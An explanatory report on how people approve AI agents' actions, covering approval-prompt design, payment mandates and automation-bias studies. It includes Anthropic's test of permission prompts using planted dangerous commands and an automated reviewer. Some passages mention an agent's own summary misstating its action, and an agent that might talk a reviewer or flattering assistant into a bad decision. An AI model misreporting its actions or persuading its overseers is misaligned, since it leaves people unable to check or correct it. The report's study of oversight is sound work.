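*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an approval request include a plain-language summary, a colour for reversibility (green, yellow or red), and an expandable panel with the agent's reasons. A colour is quick to read, but yellow could mean a $10 cancellation fee or a $240 one, so the request should also give the amount.

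A request can be technically detailed and still uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 user reports in which approval prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Even a short command can hide a lot, because a user who approves running a script approves everything in it. A hotel booking request that showed only a room code and a rate code would have a similar problem, since the codes are exact but mean nothing to most guests.

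In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed systems that let individual users set what an agent may do with five commercial agents. They found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial products.

### The Consent Ledger study

A longer request makes more errors visible but gives the user more to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues measured both effects in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026). They asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests in office tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, 960 in total.

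Half of the requests would have broken a restriction that the user had set at the start. Some obviously broke it, while others looked acceptable by themselves and broke it only when combined with the agent's earlier actions. The $480 hotel is a travel example of the second kind, since it exceeds the budget only when added to the flight.

| Interface | What it showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
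|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Action-grounded prompt | The exact values of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The user's restriction and all earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

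The Ledger quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact action the agent is about to take. One sentence above the buttons describes the combined effect of that action and the steps before it, with links to the supporting records. Reviewers have to judge for themselves whether the action breaks the restriction.

With the Ledger, the best interface, reviewers approved 29 of 120 requests they should have refused, compared with 66 of 120 with the conventional prompt. They also refused more legitimate requests with the Ledger and took about twice as long.

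The extra time is worthwhile when a lot of money is at stake. In the earlier example, a non-refundable room costs $400, 5 per cent of bookings are wrong, and a false rejection costs $30. If the study's rates carried over, replacing the conventional prompt with the Ledger would prevent another $6.17 of loss per booking on average. The extra false rejections would cost $1.66 and the extra time about 14 cents. If the user could cancel the room for $10, the Ledger would prevent only 15 cents of loss, so the conventional prompt would be better.

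Those figures probably overstate how well the Ledger works. Half of the requests in the study were violations, which gave reviewers reason to stay alert, and a traveller who sees one bad request in 20 may read less carefully.

The chronological log cut approvals of violating requests from 66 to 39, which was most of the total improvement. Reviewers approved ten fewer violating requests with the Ledger than with the log. Both contain exactly the same facts, so this comparison isolates the effect of arranging them differently, but the study doesn't establish with much confidence whether the Ledger's organisation helps.

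A difference of ten is small with only 20 people per interface. Each person judged six violating requests, so two or three careless reviewers in one group could account for much of the gap. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. Under their model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95 per cent credible interval). The Ledger may therefore be much better than the log or slightly worse.

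The result is uncertain even without the adjustment. A simple calculation that treats all the decisions as independent gives a range from a 20-point reduction to a 3-point increase. To detect a difference of this size reliably, a study would need roughly 450 violating requests per interface, nearly four times as many as this study had. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

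The evidence on speed is a little stronger. Reviewers were about five seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, and the interval for the difference just excludes zero. Reading the combined effect in a single sentence seems to save them some of the work of piecing it together. But a single sentence may be too compressed for complicated cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface.

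### Approving a plan or its steps

A user can review the whole plan before the agent starts, review each action as it comes up, or do both. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these arrangements in a study of 248 people using a simulated assistant. One group could edit the assistant's plan, another could check and correct each step, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The six tasks included buying currency, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan.

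The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The study still shows which kind of review can catch which kind of error.

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. So it always missed a transaction unless someone changed the plan. Among the people who couldn't edit the plan, 80 to 89 per cent trusted it, and none got a correct result. Checking the steps didn't help, because the missing transaction never came up for approval. When people could edit the plan, 10 to 13 per cent of the results were correct.

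For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried the plan out. With step-by-step checks, the share of correct results rose from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent, so most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

People's edits also made the plan worse on average when the original was perfect. In a task about setting alarms, correct results fell from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent when people could edit the plan. Some of this may be due to the study's strict format for plans, which a traveller wouldn't have to follow. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement made a significant difference to the share of correct results, and doing both was more demanding.

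People seem to engage more with plans than with single permission prompts. Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But a plan approved before the search can't include the final price, the refund terms or the dates the agent later enters on the page.

For the Chicago trip, the user could first approve a plan to fly on Monday, stay two nights, return on Wednesday and spend less than $900. If the meeting has moved to Thursday, this is when the user should notice. The second approval should come just before payment and show the actual bookings. Approving the searches in between would add little, because searches don't commit the user to anything.

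### When the agent describes its own action

If the agent writes the approval request, an error in its work can make the description wrong too. Suppose it means to select 16 November but clicks on 23 November. Its summary will probably say 16 November, and the user will approve the request without knowing that the booking is for the 23rd. Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch in their travel task.

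The software should therefore take the dates, price and name from the order it is about to submit, or from the hotel's own preview of it. Hossain and colleagues follow this principle in the Ledger, which relies on a separate record of the agent's tool calls, never on the agent's account of them. Ordinary code can insert the recorded values into fixed sentences such as "Cancelling costs $240", so the request is readable even though the model doesn't write it.

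It is harder to decide whether the request should include the agent's reasons. AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's chain of reasoning because it considers the proposed action alone too little for a meaningful review. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer in Claude Code doesn't see the agent's own messages, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

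A note that the agent "assumed the meeting is near the airport" could reveal a mistake to a traveller that the price and dates would not. But a confident explanation of why the hotel is ideal could persuade them not to check the dates. It seems best to show the recorded facts first and the agent's reasons in a separate panel, labelled as the agent's own.

Even a summary based on independent records can be wrong. In the Consent Ledger study, reviewers saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software that produces these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It found 86 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64 per cent when parts of the record were missing. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause automation bias, and propose testing whether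 reviewers notice summaries that are deliberately wrong.

The line about differences from the original request is especially prone to this problem. Code can compare $910 with a $900 limit, but if the user asked for "somewhere quiet", a model has to judge whether the hotel qualifies. If the model misses a difference, the user could take the empty line to mean there isn't one. Quoting the user's words beside the booking would at least let the user notice that they asked for a quiet hotel and that nothing on the screen mentions noise.

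## Tying an approval to one payment

An approval protects the user only if the payment matches the payee, amount and item the user approved. The software that asked for approval can check this, but it often comes from the same company as the agent. An agent with a saved card number could show the user a $420 room and then pay $480 for it, or pay a different hotel, and neither the hotel nor the bank could tell, because they cannot see what the user approved. Several payment schemes now attach the approval to the payment, so that someone other than the agent can check whether the two match.

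### Dynamic linking in European law

European law dealt with a similar problem before AI agents began to shop. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers customers who authenticate a remote payment, for instance in a banking app. Because such payments carry a higher risk of fraud, the regulation ties the authentication to one amount and one payee, a rule called dynamic linking. The chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* sets out four requirements:

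1. The payer knows the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to both.
3. The bank or other payment provider accepts the code only for that amount and payee.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Under these rules, a code for a $430 payment to an airline wouldn't work for $490, or for $430 to a reseller. The provider must also prevent tampering with the information the payer sees, which is harder if an agent relays the payment details in its own words.

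The code doesn't depend on what the payer is buying, though. If the agent switches to a flight a week later with the same payee and fare, the code stays valid. One code can also cover a batch of payments, and is then specific to the total and the payees. A traveller could approve a flight and hotel together for $850, and the code would stay valid if the flight went up by $60 and the hotel came down by $60.

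### How AP2 adds the item

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* links each payment to a record of the purchase. It does this with two mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. (Articles about the first version use other names. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*, for example, describes an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate.)

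AP2 relies on two standard tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key, which lets others check who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it since. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing a single character of the document changes the hash.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The seller's signed offer and its hash | The payee, the amount, the card or account, and the same hash |
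| Who signs if the user is present | The user | The user |
| Who signs under preset limits | The user signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase | The user signs the limits, and the agent signs the payment |
| Who checks | The seller | The wallet provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the order of events. If the user is present to approve the Chicago hotel, it would go like this:

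1. The agent puts together the booking, and the hotel returns a signed offer.
2. The agent asks the user's wallet provider which cards are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that displays them to the user.
4. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet provider, which checks it and returns a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
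6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel compares the mandate with its current offer and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate contains the hash of the same offer.
8. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts.

If the hotel raises its price from $420 to $480 after step 4, the new offer has a different hash, so the old mandates don't match it and the hotel returns an error. Changing the dates at the same price also produces a new hash, a change that dynamic linking doesn't detect.

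The payment companies can check the hash without seeing what the user bought. They might still be able to guess the purchase, because a hotel sells a limited number of combinations of room and date, and a program could compute the hash of each one. AP2 therefore requires the seller to use a type of signature that differs each time, which makes guessing impractical.

AP2 allows a language model to run the agent but not the trusted surface, and it requires ordinary code to do all the checking. These rules follow the principle that an approval request should take its facts from the order, not from the agent's account of it. But AP2 leaves the contents of the offer to other standards, so the user sees the cancellation fee only if the hotel's offer includes it.

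In one arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's, and sellers accept the signature because they trust the company. The mandate then shows that the company vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the company's software is at fault.

AP2 says that an ordinary checkout page can often replace mandates when the user is present. Google's hotel booking in AI Mode, where the user pays through Google Pay, is close to this arrangement. Mandates matter more when the agent deals with the seller on the user's behalf, and most when the user is no longer present.

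### Buying later under preset limits

A user can also ask an agent to buy something later, without another approval. The user signs "open" versions of the two mandates, which contain limits on the purchase instead of its final details. They also contain the agent's public key, so another program that steals them can't use them. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the final mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The seller and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within the user's limits.

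The standard limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for the amount, a list of allowed payees or cards, the dates on which the agent may pay, and how often it may use the mandate again. For repeated use there is also a total budget, which the verifier checks by adding the new payment to the earlier ones:

new payment + payments already made ≤ budget

With a $900 budget for the Chicago trip, the agent could pay $430 for the flight, but the rule would then block a $480 hotel because the total would be $910. If the user set only a $500 limit per payment, the agent could book both. The problem is worse with repeated payments, since an agent that may spend up to $200 a month for 12 months can spend $2,400 if there is no budget.

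The limits on the purchase itself are narrower. A user can restrict the sellers and list acceptable items by identifier, such as the red and blue versions of a shoe, but a traveller would have to list particular flights or rooms. AP2 has no standard limit for arrival times or refund terms, and its date limit applies to the payment, not the flight. Developers can define new limits if they specify how to check them.

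AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 translates directly into a limit on the amount, but "close to the main stage" can only become a limit on the seats if somebody lists the acceptable ones.

Software that writes a spending limit can get the units wrong. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but the example below the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read this as cents would allow about a dollar, and a developer who mistook cents for dollars could allow a hundred times too much.

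Several rules limit what an agent can do with an open mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry, and the mandates in its examples last an hour. An agent may not present an open mandate for another purchase until it has received a rejection of the previous one. If the connection times out and no receipt arrives, the agent must find out what happened before it tries again, which should prevent a double booking. That protection depends partly on the agent's software obeying the rule.

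The seller can also refuse to rely on the limits. If the hotel isn't sure its room is what the user wanted, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact booking.

### Mastercard, Visa and Stripe

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a project with Google designed to work with AP2 and other protocols. The draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (Mastercard, 2026), has two modes. In immediate mode, the user approves the final purchase and the agent only forwards the signed approval, which lasts about 15 minutes. In autonomous mode, the user signs limits that last from one to 30 days, and the agent signs each purchase with its own key. This signature lasts about five minutes.

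Mastercard distinguishes between limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the payee, and fields that only describe the product, such as its brand, colour or size. A user who asks for a quiet room under $450 should expect the scheme to enforce only the price.

Visa has a similar scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in which the customer approves purchase instructions. According to the payment company Juspay, the user chooses a product and a saved card, then authenticates with a passkey on a Visa page, which allows the software to set up a payment instruction. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* says the agent receives an identifier for the instruction and needs it for later requests. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* says the instruction is recorded to verify that the agent follows it. A purchase that fails this check presumably doesn't go through.

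Stripe, a payment processor, has a different approach that also works on websites that haven't adopted a new protocol. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains how an agent sends a "spend request" to Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The request includes the amount, a description of at least 100 characters, and usually the seller. If the customer approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card number, which the agent enters in the ordinary payment form. If the price rises, the agent has to ask the customer to approve the new total.

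Link's weakness is that the approval covers less than the request appears to. Link tells users that they are approving only the amount and are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. The description comes from the agent's side, so it could list 16 November when the date on the hotel's form is 23 November. With AP2, the hotel's signed offer would at least show the user the wrong date, 23 November.

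| Scheme | What the agent receives | Limits | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A payment token | Amount, payee, items, budget, payment dates | The seller or payment company rejects the mandate and returns an error |
| Verifiable Intent | A token, when used with Mastercard Agent Pay | Amount, payee and approved items, with a time limit | The payment fails verification |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A token that only that agent can use | The customer's instruction and spending limits | Visa's platform checks the purchase against the instruction |
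| Stripe spend requests | Usually a one-time card number | The approved amount, plus caps per purchase, per day and per 30 days | A charge above the approved amount requires a new request, but a different product at the same price can go through |

None of these schemes gives the agent the user's real card number. This limits theft, since a stolen one-time card can pay for at most one purchase, but it doesn't help the agent choose the right hotel. Stripe advises developers to save even the one-time number in a file, because it could otherwise remain in the model's conversation record.

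Timing can defeat a spend request too. The customer has 30 minutes to answer, but Stripe's command-line tool stops waiting after ten by default. A user who approves after 20 minutes could assume that the room is booked when the agent has already given up. (Link's help page adds to the confusion by giving the deadline as 30 minutes in one answer and ten in another.)

Hotels that charge on arrival may cause further trouble. According to Link, a seller has seven days to collect a payment after the card is authorised, and the authorisation then expires. The Chicago guest arrives eleven days after making the request, so if the hotel authorised the card at once but waited until check-in to collect, it could no longer do so.

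Businesses can set limits on the card an agent uses. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows how to create a card that works only for airlines and hotels, and how to cap each charge and the monthly total. The business can also have its own software approve or decline each charge before it goes through. Such a card would stop an agent from spending the travel budget on headphones, but not from buying a flight to the wrong city.

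Like a software hold, these checks work only if the agent has no other way to pay. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, rejects a purchase if the agent submits it without the necessary mandates, but other websites don't require them.

### A flight booked by an agent

The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that four companies had completed a live flight booking in which an AI agent paid. Booked AI supplied the agent, Travelport connected it to the airline, Basis Theory stored the card details, and Mastercard handled the payment and the record of approval.

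The agent found a current fare through Travelport, and the customer confirmed the flight and price in the conversation. The agent then paid with a token through Mastercard's system, while Basis Theory held the card number. Verifiable Intent linked the customer's approval to the payment. After the payment was authorised, Travelport's and the airline's systems issued the ticket. The airline was the seller throughout, so the customer's money didn't pass through another company's checkout.

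For someone approving the Chicago flight, the useful part is that the payment is tied to the approved price. If the fare had risen from $430 to $490 after approval, the payment shouldn't have gone through. The companies say that a mismatch would have stopped this booking and that another purchase would have needed a new approval.

The account comes from the companies involved, all of which have products to sell. It describes one successful booking on an unnamed airline, which shows that the parts can work together but not how often they do. It gives no indication that anyone tried a wrong fare or passenger name to see whether the system would reject it. That would test the approval better than a booking in which everything matched.

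If the agent wrote the message that the customer confirmed in the conversation, a mistake in that message could have become part of the approval. A separate screen showing details from the airline's own offer would reduce this risk, as AP2's trusted surface is meant to do.

### What a signature can't show

A signature proves that the user, or a company acting for the user, approved this booking, but not that the booking suits the user. If the user approves a flight that lands after the meeting starts, every signature will be valid and every hash will match. AP2 presents signed intent as an answer to agents that misread requests or make up product details. Signed intent catches these errors if they make the purchase differ from the approval, but not if they were already in the approved proposal.

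In the earlier estimate, which used invented values, an approval gate stopped 53 per cent of errors. If a payment scheme blocked purchases without approval, so that the agent always paused, the gate would stop 56 per cent. To stop many more errors, the approval request would have to show more of them or the user would have to catch more of them.

A user who sets limits in advance has no specific flight or hotel to look at, so they have to anticipate what could go wrong. Someone who allows up to $500 for a flight to Chicago may not think to exclude flights that arrive after their meeting, and AP2's standard limits offer no simple way to do so. Listing two acceptable flights instead would avoid this problem, but the agent then couldn't buy a better flight that appears later.

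The user's plans can also change. A 30-day permission remains valid even if the meeting is cancelled on the second day, unless the user remembers to withdraw it. In Link, disconnecting an agent cancels its open requests and unused cards.

A limit does cap the loss. Under the values assumed earlier for interruptions, asking about each booking was worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than $20. By that measure, preset limits are enough for a taxi fare or a room with a small cancellation fee, but the agent should ask again before buying a non-refundable $430 flight. Concert tickets that sell out within minutes are a harder case, because they may be gone before the user can approve the exact seats.

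## Automation bias and how well people catch errors at the prompt

A payment scheme can check that a purchase matches its approval, but usually only the traveller can tell that the trip is wrong. The earlier estimate for approval gates used an invented figure, assuming that people refuse 70 per cent of the errors they can see. Since the 1990s, researchers have often found much lower rates when testing how well people check automated advice in cockpits, hospitals and coding tools.

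### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is accepting an automated system's proposals without checking them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

A user makes an error of commission by approving the agent's request to book the Chicago hotel from 23 November when their calendar shows the meeting on 17 November. An error of omission can happen when the dates are right but the trip costs $910, and the agent has left the line for differences from the original request empty. The user makes this error by taking the empty line to mean that nothing is wrong and not adding up the prices.

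Two other weaknesses can also lead people to approve a prompt carelessly. Habituation is the weakening of attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times, such as a cookie notice. It doesn't require any trust in the system. People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. A baggage screener is more likely to miss a knife if knives appear in one bag in a thousand than if they appear in one in ten, even without a computer giving advice.

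Users may miss a wrong booking because they defer to the agent, because repeated prompts have habituated them to approving without reading, or because wrong bookings are rare, and the remedies differ. Showing the airline's own record may help a user who defers to the agent, but not one who no longer reads the prompt. Asking for approval less often should reduce habituation, but wrong bookings would be just as rare among the remaining requests. A traveller who approves a bad booking after forty good ones may be affected by all three problems, and most experiments don't separate them.

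### Students and pilots with an unreliable assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes how 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone.

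Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Out of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave wrong instructions for the other six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

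Students made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated how often the aid was right. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They knew it made mistakes but often didn't check. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A booking agent could likewise prevent more mistakes than it causes, while introducing some that travellers would rarely make themselves.

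In another experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did working in pairs. Telling students that they must verify the instructions didn't significantly improve results either.

Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the normal training. The explanation didn't reduce errors of omission. A line above the payment button asking the user to check the details carefully would probably help very little.

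Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to the warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning wasn't enough on its own to diagnose a fire. People's descriptions of how they check an automated system can therefore be unreliable.

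Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and proposed that attention helps explain both. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as the joystick did in the simulator. If so, a user who approves a hotel on the way to a meeting is likely to check it less well than one who sits down to read the request, even if both are equally sceptical of AI.

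### When experts receive wrong advice

Experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

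| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they still gave the wrong one more than half the time. The run of correct suggestions at the start is similar to trying an agent on a few easy bookings before using it for an expensive trip.

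Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked on six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, whose diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

Other studies report much smaller effects, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample exceeded 25 per cent, then saw an AI estimate and could change their answer. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. But the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the figure doesn't show how often experts resisted wrong advice. In another 29 assessments, correct advice led them to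 fix a mistake. Time pressure didn't make them switch to a wrong answer more often, but it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they switched.

People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but they were not correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. When an AI agent makes bookings, this kind of distrust leads people to reject correct ones, and the traveller may lose a good fare.

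The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. An approval prompt could have the same effect if approving a payment takes one tap but changing the date means filling in a long form.

### Learning whether to trust an assistant

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test whether people learn from experience how reliable a language-model assistant is. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers.

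The researchers told some assistants to argue for the correct answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one. In some conditions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| | Persuaded by a consistently helpful assistant | Persuaded by a consistently unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Participants learned to distrust the unhelpful assistant when they were given feedback. Without feedback, they couldn't tell the two assistants apart, and the ten-point difference in favour of the unhelpful one was not statistically reliable. They tended to rely heavily on the assistants at first, and did so less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

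The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, people got only 47 per cent of them right, although each had two possible answers. Travellers should do better with their own dates and budgets, which they already know. The results seem more relevant to judgements that a traveller can't easily check, such as whether $430 is a good fare or whether a hotel is quiet.

Jones and colleagues also found that assistants were substantially more persuasive in a conversation than when they only displayed an answer. In one experiment with feedback, participants relied on AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and on human advisers 65 per cent. Of the advisers' strategies, flattery was most strongly associated with success. A user who doubts the hotel and asks the agent about it may therefore be less likely to refuse than one who reads only the booking details.

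Travelers discover some booking mistakes only at check-in and never discover others. Someone who has approved twenty bookings without an obvious problem could easily conclude that the agent is reliable without knowing whether the bookings were good.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The studies described so far measured how people respond to advice. Anthropic tested people on actual approval requests, the permission prompts in its coding agent Claude Code. It published the results in August 2026, when it announced that an automated reviewer would replace most of these prompts by default for many customers.

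A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving it did no damage.

Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. With a sample this large, chance alone makes the figure uncertain by only about two percentage points either way. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's figures:

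| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the reviewer stopped alone. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only about 5 per cent of those it missed. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so human approval added little protection. As Willison pointed out, the reviewer still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

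People caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but part of it may be due to differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have approved things quickly from the start.

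Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, since people also missed about 83 per cent of the commands early on. Some may have arrived with the habit of approving such prompts, and few probably expected a dangerous one. They also had code to write, which competed with the prompts for their attention.

#### Approval rates in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share of commands were safe and wanted. People's responses to the planted commands are better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer to each one.

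The higher rejection rate for plans, 39 per cent, doesn't measure how often people catch errors either, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. A traveller tired of approving taxi fares could do the same, and the agent might then buy a flight without asking.

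#### How far the result applies to bookings

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that the automated reviewer worked better than people. The company also doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer refused safe commands in this experiment. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. In ordinary use, people reject only 3 per cent of prompts, so they can't be refusing many safe commands.

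Testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, whereas a traveller who approves the wrong hotel is charged for it. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual.

Other experiments suggest that people are less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine that found bias, the evidence was much weaker when experts performed realistic tasks. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but they were not working on their own projects.

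Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own approval mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

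People could catch errors in bookings more or less often than errors in shell commands. Most people find "Monday 16 November" easier to understand than a line of code. But a dangerous command can look wrong by itself, while a hotel booking for 23 November looks normal until the user compares it with the date of the meeting.

Each session contained only one planted command, so the danger was rare, which is realistic for someone using a good agent. But with only one, the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after catching a mistake. For example, a traveller who has just stopped a booking for the wrong week might read the next few requests closely.

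### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

People did much better in an experiment that let them watch the agent work. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make. The patterns included preselected boxes, hidden terms and false claims of urgency.

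Twenty-two participants each completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recordings of its work. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

The paper reports that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. But its detailed results show an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a worse result in two. In the four unchanged tasks, every participant avoided the manipulation both alone and when supervising. On average across the 16 tasks, participants avoided it 72 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent when supervising.

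Much of this success may have been due to the agent. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. Those five are closest to an approval gate, because the outcome depended on the person's answer:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected options | 33.3% | 80.0% |
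| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

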